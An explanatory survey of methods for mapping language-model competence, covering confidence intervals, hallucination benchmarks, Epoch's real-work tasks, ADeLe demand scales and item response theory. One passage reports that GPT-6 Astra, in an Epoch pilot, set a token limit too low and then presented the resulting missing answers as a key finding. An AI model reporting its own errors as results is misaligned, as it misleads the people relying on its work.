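The most direct way to find out where a model is competent is to test it in each domain. A tester lists domains, samples questions from each, grades the model's answers and reports the share that are correct. Unlike counting documents, this doesn't require access to the training text. Each score needs a confidence interval because the questions are a sample of what people might ask.

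### How many questions a domain needs

Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 questions on tax law right. Its accuracy over all the tax questions that people might ask could be well above or below 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If a share p of n answers is right, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z · √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 16 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. For 320 out of 400, which is also 80%, it runs from about 76% to 84%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so twenty times as many questions make the interval only about four times narrower.

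Higher standards take more questions to check. Even 20 right answers out of 20 give a lower limit on accuracy of only 84%, and raising that limit to 99% would take 381 right answers out of 381. The result would still be an average over the domain, which can hide a group of prompts on which the model usually fails.

A tester can look for such groups by dividing the domains more finely, but every division multiplies the number of questions needed. A map of 42 topics with 400 questions each needs 16,800 questions, all with reliable answers. Separating three levels of difficulty and two languages raises that to 100,800. Real benchmarks often have far fewer questions per domain. GDPx, which Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, has 206 tasks across 11 domains, or about 19 each. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects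 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with between two and seven in each of 11 themes. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and a coding tool, solved 49 of them, which gives an interval of about 90% to 99.6% for its true success rate. It solved both of the particle physics problems, but that result is compatible with any true rate above 34%.

Small samples can also make a model look weaker in some topics than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 42 topics, and each topic has 20 questions, there is about a 75% chance that the model will score 60% or less in at least one topic. Retesting the lowest-scoring topics on new questions would expose most of these false alarms.

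The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they may not be. Some of the physics problems about the electronic structure of materials build on one another. When the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked on them with web search, it made a sign error that spoiled later answers. This error is largely why it solved 21 of the 50 problems with web search but 26 without. Linked answers carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

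### Letting a program choose the groups

Grouping scores by subject can hide a weakness that affects several subjects. A model that misreads units, for example, will lose a few marks in chemistry and a few in engineering without looking weak in either. Several methods therefore group questions automatically by the skill they test.

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had a language model write out the steps needed to answer each of about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and name the skill behind each step. They then grouped questions by skill across benchmarks, which gave them hundreds of groups without any new questions. The overall accuracies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro differed by only 0.4%, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar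 mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Sending each question to the model with the best record on its skills raised accuracy by 3%, so a model's record on a skill gave some indication of how it would do on questions outside the sample used to form the groups.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree, with broad ones near the root and narrow ones on the branches, and identifies the skills on which a model does badly. If a narrow skill has too few questions for a useful confidence interval, the tester can use the result for the broader skill above it.

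Grouping can also help in designing a test. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that are easy for people but that models get wrong. They began with 500 trial prompts under five broad headings, such as visual perception, but one prompt often tested several skills. They labelled and clustered the prompts by skill into 23 narrower categories, then wrote new questions for those categories. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest skills.

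None of these methods removes the sampling problem. A program that searches hundreds of groups for low scores will find some by chance, as a person would, and may give them plausible names. It should look for weak groups in one half of the questions, then measure the model's accuracy on those groups in the other half.

### What a model knows and what it guesses

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, distinguishes wrong answers from "I don't know" responses, which accuracy alone counts the same way. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics.

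Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain how the benchmark works. A program built on GPT-5 writes questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models answer without search tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The benchmark reports three scores:

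accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

index = 100 · (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is thus the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. The results at launch show how the scores can diverge. In this table, the published figures for accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the index determine the rest:

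| Model (November 2025) | Accuracy | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index | Correct as a share of correct and incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5's share of wrong answers was ten percentage points higher. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, but its answers were right slightly less often than GPT-5's. It answered so few questions correctly that even its occasional wrong answers outnumbered the correct ones. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right.

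By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the best index had risen from 4.8 to 44 (GPT-6 Astra) and the best accuracy from 39% to 67% (Claude Fable 5.1). Models still differed widely in how often they guessed. In the firm's tests that fall, the hallucination rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If two models with those rates both had an accuracy of 60%, the first would answer about 24% of all questions wrongly and the second under 2%. Ignoring partial answers, about 72% of the first model's answers would be right, compared with 97% of the second's.

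MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A program that refused every question would have a rate of zero and an index of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. A useful map therefore has to show, for each domain, both how often a model answers correctly and how often it guesses when it lacks the answer.

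The best model depended on the domain. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science but sixteenth overall. For current models, Artificial Analysis publishes a chart that colours the best score in each domain green and the worst red. The colours show which model to prefer for a legal question, but not whether that model is better at law than at health, since it could be green in both and still have a much lower index in one.

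Even the underlying scores may not be comparable between domains, because the questions in one domain may be harder than those in another. The questions are also deliberately hard, so an accuracy of 50% in law is a poor estimate of how a model would do on the legal questions that ordinary users ask. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

The topics average about 143 questions each, so an accuracy near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 points either way. The firm has published a tenth of the questions, or about 14 per topic. If a model answers 7 of 14 correctly, the interval for its accuracy runs from 27% to 73%. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the public set to judge single domains.

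### Equal scores on an index, unequal work

A composite score hides more variation in competence than a domain score does. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also publishes versions for particular fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the software engineering version, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164.

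Differences between models can be larger on work that no benchmark in the index resembles. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. None of the six met those standards. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, but it averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

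An earlier round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). With so few tasks, a 50-point change in one score would move a model's average by four or five points. A 17-point gap is therefore hard to attribute to one unlucky task, but it was measured only on one organisation's work.

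The October results also suggest why a list of subjects can miss a weakness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. A single research project can include both kinds. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A test of coding skill might have passed the program GPT-6 Astra wrote without checking the conclusion it drew from the results.

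Epoch also changes its set of tasks as models improve. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing mastered tasks keeps a benchmark informative about progress, but it makes the average score on the remaining tasks a worse measure of competence at the whole job.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

A model that solves hard problems in a subject may still fail on easy ones. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models made more errors on items that people expect to be harder, but the researchers found no level of difficulty at which the models were free of errors. The newer models also declined fewer questions than the older ones and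 gave more wrong answers instead.

Models have improved greatly since then, and *Humanity's First Exam* tests whether they are now dependable on easy questions. It has 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all. At least three of four people solved the original prompt in each family without calculators or other aids. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The researchers also estimated how often a model would be right on all of 16 attempts at a family, four per prompt. The same five models averaged 86%.

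Requiring all four tries to be correct magnifies small failure rates. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of its six runs, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain no error, so the estimated chance of four successes is 33%. The best models can still be consistent, despite the drop from 98% to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got all four tries right on 97.5% of prompts. The figures are close because it fails about a dozen prompts nearly every time and solves nearly all the others every time. By contrast, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 84% of prompts at least once in four tries but only 53% on all four. Voting over repeated answers could therefore help Flash-Lite but would hardly change Astra's results.

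Accuracy also differed by type of task. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of families with 16 successes was 97.5% in mathematics and symbol handling, and 69.9% in vision. Lowering its reasoning setting cut the first figure to 55.1% but the second only to 66.8%, so a change in settings can redraw one part of a map and leave another almost as it was. The intervals are wide where families are few. With 18 families in reasoning and language, Carbon's score of 83.7% has an interval of 67% to 100%. (Kelly and colleagues resample whole families to calculate these, because related prompts aren't independent.)

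People did worst on mathematical prompts and best on visual ones, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Prompts that all four people solved were no easier for the models than prompts that one person missed. A tester who mainly samples questions people find hard could therefore miss a model's weakest area. This is one reason to describe difficulty by the abilities a task demands rather than by how people score.

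Even a very fine map of skills would miss many of these failures. When a model failed one prompt, it was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three in the family, although all four test the same skill in nearly the same way. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt had 78 failed attempts and the other three had 11 in total, so something other than the skill that defines the category made it hard.

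The exam includes only prompts that had already made some model fail, so it can't show how common such failures are in everyday use or settle whether current models have an error-free region of the kind Zhou and colleagues looked for in 2024. Despite this selection, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical families, with an interval of 95% to 100%, so it could have such a region in simple symbolic tasks. No model comes close to error-free performance in vision.

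### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

A test can also mislead because its answer key contains errors. If a share e of the reference answers is wrong, a model that is always right scores at most 1 − e. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would therefore score at most about 84%. Adding more questions of the same quality would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error in the score.

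This problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the answer key. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's physics answers wrong. When consulted, the experts who had set the problems found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. Astra still failed one problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The intended solution depends partly on interpreting the question's terms loosely, and no other model solved the problem either.

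Checking only the disagreements can miss mistakes that the model and the answer key share. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number and the model and the expert solved the problem independently, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. The grader can also be wrong. Kelly and colleagues had a second model audit the answers marked wrong in their test, and it judged about 3% of them possibly correct.

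Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training text, the model may recall them without being able to answer similar ones. This contamination can distort a map of competence more than it distorts a single average, because it raises scores mainly in domains with popular public tests. Testers therefore keep questions private. AA-Omniscience withholds 90% of its questions, and Humanity's First Exam withholds 432 of 544.

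Another check is to compare a model's results on an old test and a new equivalent. Epoch's researchers had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game released nearly a decade ago, and then its 2026 sequel, which the models knew less about. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a model that had only memorised advice about the original would probably have done badly at the sequel.

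## Mapping competence by what a task demands

A model may get a tax question wrong because it doesn't know the law or because it makes an arithmetic mistake, and a score for tax law doesn't distinguish these causes. A tester can instead rate how much each question demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, then measure how the model's success rate falls as each demand rises. If this works, the tester can predict how the model will do in a subject it hasn't been tested on by rating the new prompts on the same scales.

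The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published a later version under the same title in 2026, with a long supplement of further tests.

### Rating questions on 18 scales

ADeLe has 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating a question's demands from 0 (no demand) to 5+. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural sciences, the formal sciences (such as mathematics and computing), the applied sciences, the social sciences and humanities, and everyday life.

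The remaining two rubrics cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or online. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten easy sums, marked right only if all ten answers are right, have a higher volume than one sum but need no more quantitative reasoning. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a blind guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

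The rubric has a description and three example questions for each level. The levels are meant to be logarithmic, with about a tenth as many people able to answer at each step up. For example, one medical question is rated 5 for applied-science knowledge (including medicine), 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 289,944 demand ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample independently and then reached a consensus. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give, the five people's independent ratings agreed with one another at 0.83 on average, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the consensus at 0.86. Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions hardly changed GPT-4o's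 ratings.

The human raters and GPT-4o disagreed widely on some questions. The humans gave 0 for applied-science knowledge to a question about the results of fertilisation, presumably because it is basic biology, while GPT-4o gave it 4. Zhou and colleagues don't treat the human ratings as the truth, since ratings can also be judged by how well they predict which questions a model gets right.

Demand ratings can explain why a model seems able to reason on one test but not on another. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, is nearly perfect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scores 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Zhou and colleagues found that GSM8K demands little reasoning, while the easy olympiad problems mostly rate about 3 for reasoning demand and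 many more of the hard ones rate 4. A claim that the model can reason should therefore specify the level of demand.

Other tests become harder for reasons unrelated to the ability they are said to measure. GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert science questions that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, mainly demands specialised knowledge. In a set of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, adding more pieces mostly increases the volume of work. A model that fails on the larger puzzles may be able to apply the rules at any single step but still make a mistake somewhere in a long solution.

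### From answers to an ability score

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, a tester runs the model on all the rated questions. For each level, the tester keeps the questions with that rating for natural science and no higher rating on any other scale. This excludes the medical question above, because its applied-science rating of 5 exceeds its natural-science rating of 4. Without this filter, a model might fail an easy science question because the question is harder on another scale. The filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions.

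The tester then works out the share of correct answers at each level and fits a falling S-shaped curve, called the characteristic curve:

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, p(d) is the model's expected success rate at that level, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, defined as the level at which success is 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Repeating the procedure for every rubric gives 18 abilities, which form the model's ability profile.

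An ability is more stable than an average score. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. If a tester repeated the 699 questions at level 5 until they dominated the set, the model's average would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would not change, so its ability would stay the same.

### Why an ability of 4 is not reliable success at level 4

By definition, a model with an ability of 4 fails half of the level-4 questions on the curve. To find the level at which it reaches a higher success rate τ, solve the formula for d:

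d = a − (1/k) · ln[ τ / (1 − τ) ]

For τ = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the level for 90% success lies 2.2/k below the ability. With an ability of 4, different slopes give:

| Slope k | Success at level 3 | Level for 90% success | Level for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | −0.4 | −5.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 3.3 | 2.5 |

A negative level means the model would miss the target even on questions that demand nothing. Two models with the same ability can therefore have very different domains of competence at τ = 0.9. Anyone who needs reliable answers should look at the slope as well as the ability, but a published profile shows only the abilities.

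The ratings separated successes from failures well for attention (finding specific items in a text) and for recognising what one does and doesn't know, where the curves were steep. They did this least well for the social sciences and humanities, where the curves were flat.

In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upward. For a strong model, this is almost the same as the 50% level. With a = 4 and k = 1, for example, the area is 4.02. For a weak model with a flat curve, the two can differ a lot. With a = 1 and k = 0.5, the area is 1.95, although the model fails half the questions at level 1. Using the area avoids negative abilities but overstates the ability of weak models.

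### What the profiles showed

The researchers profiled 15 models from three families, ranging from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to its reasoning model o1, which got 84%. Abilities in the knowledge areas depended mostly on model size. They were high in very large models and low in small ones, including those trained on a larger model's outputs (distillation). This is consistent with Li's finding that better training has not replaced parameters as a way to store rare facts.

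Models trained to reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect. They were also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other people's beliefs, and even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. The result on beliefs comes from only about 340 questions. Spatial reasoning improved less in the distilled models than in the full-sized ones.

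In both the Llama and the distilled Qwen families, the largest model was barely more able than the next largest. Average scores also level off, but partly because they can't exceed 100%. Abilities have no such ceiling, so their levelling off is better evidence of diminishing returns.

Comparisons between model families are less reliable. The distilled Qwen models were trained to reason and the Llama models were not, but the two families also differ in base model and training data. The study did not include the same Qwen models without reasoning training, which would have isolated the effect of that training.

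### Comparing abilities with demands

A profile can also predict success on a single question. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) facing a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the second ability, 2, is well below the demand of 4. This gap also explains the failure, and suggests that the model would probably succeed if that ability were higher or that demand lower.

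Turning this comparison into a probability is harder. If every curve has a slope of 1, the chances of success on each scale taken alone are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Different ways of combining them give very different predictions:

| Rule | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the four | 12% |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 52% |
| Ordinary average | 67% |

The example assumes something like the first rule, in which strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues tested a family of averages on the real data, after adding a term for guessing. A compromise between the geometric mean and the ordinary average ranked questions best, with an AUROC of 0.76. Without the guessing term, that compromise predicts 57% success in the four-ability example, so it would not predict failure.

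The formula's predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. It can rank questions fairly well, but its probabilities are too inaccurate for a user to compare with a threshold. The error may be partly due to the formula ignoring differences in slope between scales.

### A predictor trained on the ratings

Training a predictor on the model's results avoids having to choose a rule. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions into groups using simple tests, such as whether the logical reasoning demand is rated above 3, and predicts success from the model's results on training questions in the same group. The forest's only inputs are the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability rating, so it doesn't use the question's text.

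They compared it with two predictors that use the text. One was a random forest whose input was the average of the question's word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The other was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success. For the hardest tests they left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data. The table gives average AUROC, with the average calibration error in brackets, meaning the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates:

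| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These figures are from the preprint, and the averages give more weight to more accurate models. The *Nature* supplement gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand ratings. Two of its captions list 0.811 for new benchmarks and 0.747 for new tasks, but these appear to be swapped, because its other tables show that new benchmarks are harder.

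On familiar tasks, the demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned model did, though they were better calibrated. On unfamiliar tasks, they ranked questions better. The embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. A predictor that learns to associate chemistry words with failure, because the chemistry questions in its training data were hard, will wrongly predict failure on easy chemistry questions.

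The average hides a difference between models on new benchmarks, where the demand ratings clearly beat fine-tuning for GPT-4o (0.826 against 0.740) but barely did for o1, the strongest model tested (0.710 against 0.704). Since today's models are far stronger than o1, the o1 result is probably the better guide to how the existing questions would work for them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on new benchmarks mainly to training questions that cover too few combinations of demands, but also to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. The demand ratings kept a clearer lead in calibration, with an error for o1 of 0.015 against 0.095 for the fine-tuned model.

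Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. That is close to the preprint's AUROC on familiar tasks (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama). If the summary's figure is that AUROC, it is neither an accuracy nor a result on new tasks. The AUROC on new benchmarks was lower, at 0.83 and 0.82. An accuracy of 88% would also need to be compared with a baseline, because always predicting success would be right for 71% of GPT-4o's answers.

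### How much the 18 scales add

The supplement tests simpler sets of ratings, and some of them do surprisingly well:

| Input to the predictor | Familiar tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 |

For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The full set of ratings beats this single rating by about 0.11 on familiar tasks but by less than 0.05 on new benchmarks. One short question could therefore provide much of the benefit for ranking unfamiliar prompts, but the rubrics are still useful for understanding why a model will fail, which a single difficulty rating can't explain.

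The ratings for atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, so much of the apparent success there came from how unusual, long or guessable the questions were. These three ratings were much less useful on new benchmarks, where the six most useful ratings did almost as well as all 19.

The forest took four seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But the model first has to answer the rated questions. A reduced set of 6,179 questions, which left out most of those with nearly the same demands as another, produced nearly the same profiles. An LLM must also rate every new prompt before the forest can make a prediction, and for a short question this may take more compute than letting the model answer.

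### Item response theory

Psychologists have an older way to put people and questions on one scale. Item response theory (IRT) infers how hard each question is from who gets it right. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives its simplest form, the Rasch model:

P(model m answers question n correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bₙ))

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bₙ is the question's difficulty. If θₘ is 1 and bₙ is 2, the model has a 27% chance of answering correctly. A program fits all the abilities and difficulties together to a table of which models answered which questions correctly. A common extension gives each question its own slope, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others.

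IRT differs from ADeLe mainly in estimating a question's difficulty from models' earlier answers to it. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), for example, used the results of 100 models on 100 competition mathematics questions to fit the general features of its model. It then estimated the abilities of 28 further models from their answers to four-fifths of the questions and predicted their answers to the rest. This works because many models had already answered those questions. A user's new prompt has no such record, so a basic IRT model has no difficulty value for it.

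Some versions of IRT can handle new questions. The linear logistic test model (1973) calculates a question's difficulty as a weighted sum of the question's features, but it gives each person or model only one ability. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) proposes a version for LLMs that gives each model several abilities.

IRT's estimates also depend on which models are in the table, so adding a new generation of models can change the difficulty estimates and therefore the older models' ability estimates. ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so the model's profile stays the same when stronger models appear.

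The profile still depends on the test, though. A question whose highest rating is shared by several scales counts towards the curve for each. Judging by the number of questions in each published curve, the average question counts towards about three. If weak logic makes a model fail a question rated 4 for both logic and formal-science knowledge, its knowledge curve drops too. The supplement acknowledges that the curves depend on how demands are combined in the chosen questions.

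IRT has an advantage over demand ratings when a question is hard for a reason that no rubric describes, as with the spatial prompt that most models failed in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Demand ratings would probably be similar for that prompt and the three easier ones in its family. IRT would give it a higher difficulty than the others, but only after models had failed it.

### Missing hard questions and a dated annotator

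ADeLe's scales are open-ended, but it has a limited set of questions. The curves include 1,390 level-5 questions for applied-science knowledge, but only 51 for quantitative reasoning and 13 for modelling other people's beliefs. On certain scales, some of the tested models still succeeded on more than half of the level-5 questions, so the level at which their success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the range of the data.

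To fit a curve in such cases, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and give this assumption half the total weight. The assumption barely narrows down the ability of a model that is almost always right up to level 5. With a slope of 1, abilities of 10 and 14 both imply more than 99% success at level 5 and less than 1% at level 20. Measuring current models' abilities meaningfully on the scales they have mastered would therefore require much harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

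The choice of annotator has only a modest effect on the predictor's accuracy. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead of GPT-4o, the predictor's AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, it was 0.80 and 0.71. But people had mostly designed these questions for models of the same generation as the annotators, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o could tell a level-7 problem from a level-9 one when it could solve neither.

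Errors in the original benchmarks also limit the predictor, because no rating of a question's demands can predict a failure caused by a wrong answer key. The supplement lists a question that GPT-4o failed despite its moderate demands. It asked which post the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister, and the reference answer is a European Commission post he took up in 2004. Kallas had been finance minister and prime minister in between, so the answer key appears to be wrong.

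### Are the levels equally far apart?

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tested the assumption that one-tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below. They rated questions from five sources with known human results, including international school tests. An LLM then estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. A question's level is L = −log_B(share correct), so the share shrinks by a factor of B with each level.

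The estimated base, the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each level, was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. Going up two levels would thus cut that share by a factor of about 290 for attention but only 26 for knowledge. Higher comprehension ratings were barely associated with lower human success. Abilities of 4 in knowledge and 4 in attention are therefore not equivalent, although a profile chart shows them at the same distance from its centre.

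The exact bases are uncertain because they rest on an LLM's estimates. The researchers tested such estimates by giving LLMs a subgroup's results and having them estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the LLMs made the estimates worse on that test.

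Recalibrating the scales would change the profiles and the output of any formula that subtracts demands from abilities, but it would barely affect the random forest. A decision tree tests only whether a rating is above or below some value, so stretching a scale without reordering its levels leaves the tree's groups the same.

Romero and colleagues' paper shares several authors with the ADeLe paper, so it extends the method but isn't an independent check. Other 2026 papers use demand ratings for new purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes prompts by their 18 demand levels to study models' propensities, meaning their tendencies rather than their abilities. In *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM rates each task from 0 to 5 on 16 similar scales, and the system uses the ratings to guide how a model reasons. These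 uses suggest that other researchers find the ratings practical, but they don't test the AUROC figures for new benchmarks.

### Narrow gaps in broad categories

ADeLe's rubric for applied-science knowledge covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most engineering, so a model that knows a lot about medicine but little about law gets one ability score for both. That score averages out differences that a subject test can reveal. Artificial Analysis, for example, found that different models led in law and in health.

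The problem is worse for single facts. A question about a famous treaty and one about an obscure treaty might both rate 4 for social-science knowledge, if both need specialist study, even though the training text mentions the famous one a thousand times as often. The atypicality rubric may catch some of this difference, but it measures how unusual the question is, not how often the fact appears. This may be why the curves for social-science knowledge are so flat, since history, literature and art contain many facts that a model can't work out from others.

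Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly, even if the question's ratings stay the same. ADeLe reduces a prompt to 19 numbers, which discards the names, topic and wording that would distinguish these cases. A predictor that works from the text keeps these details but may learn patterns that hold only in the benchmarks it was trained on.

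## Predicting success from the text of the prompt

A predictor can also work from the prompt's own words, without rating its demands first. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed training a separate model, called an assessor, on the record of another system's successes and failures. To build one for a language model, a tester runs the model on several thousand prompts, marks each answer right or wrong, and turns each prompt into numbers called features. A classifier then learns to predict the marks from the features. Given the same features for a new prompt, it estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly, before the model has answered. The random forest that Zhou and colleagues trained is an assessor whose features are demand ratings.

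A simple classifier, logistic regression, adds up weighted features and squeezes the total into a probability. Suppose that training has produced

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = 2 − 0.02 · (number of words) − 1.5 · (1 if the prompt needs a calculation, otherwise 0)

A 50-word prompt that needs a calculation has s = −0.5, so the assessor predicts a 38% chance of success. If the same-length prompt needs no calculation, s = 1 and the chance is 73%.

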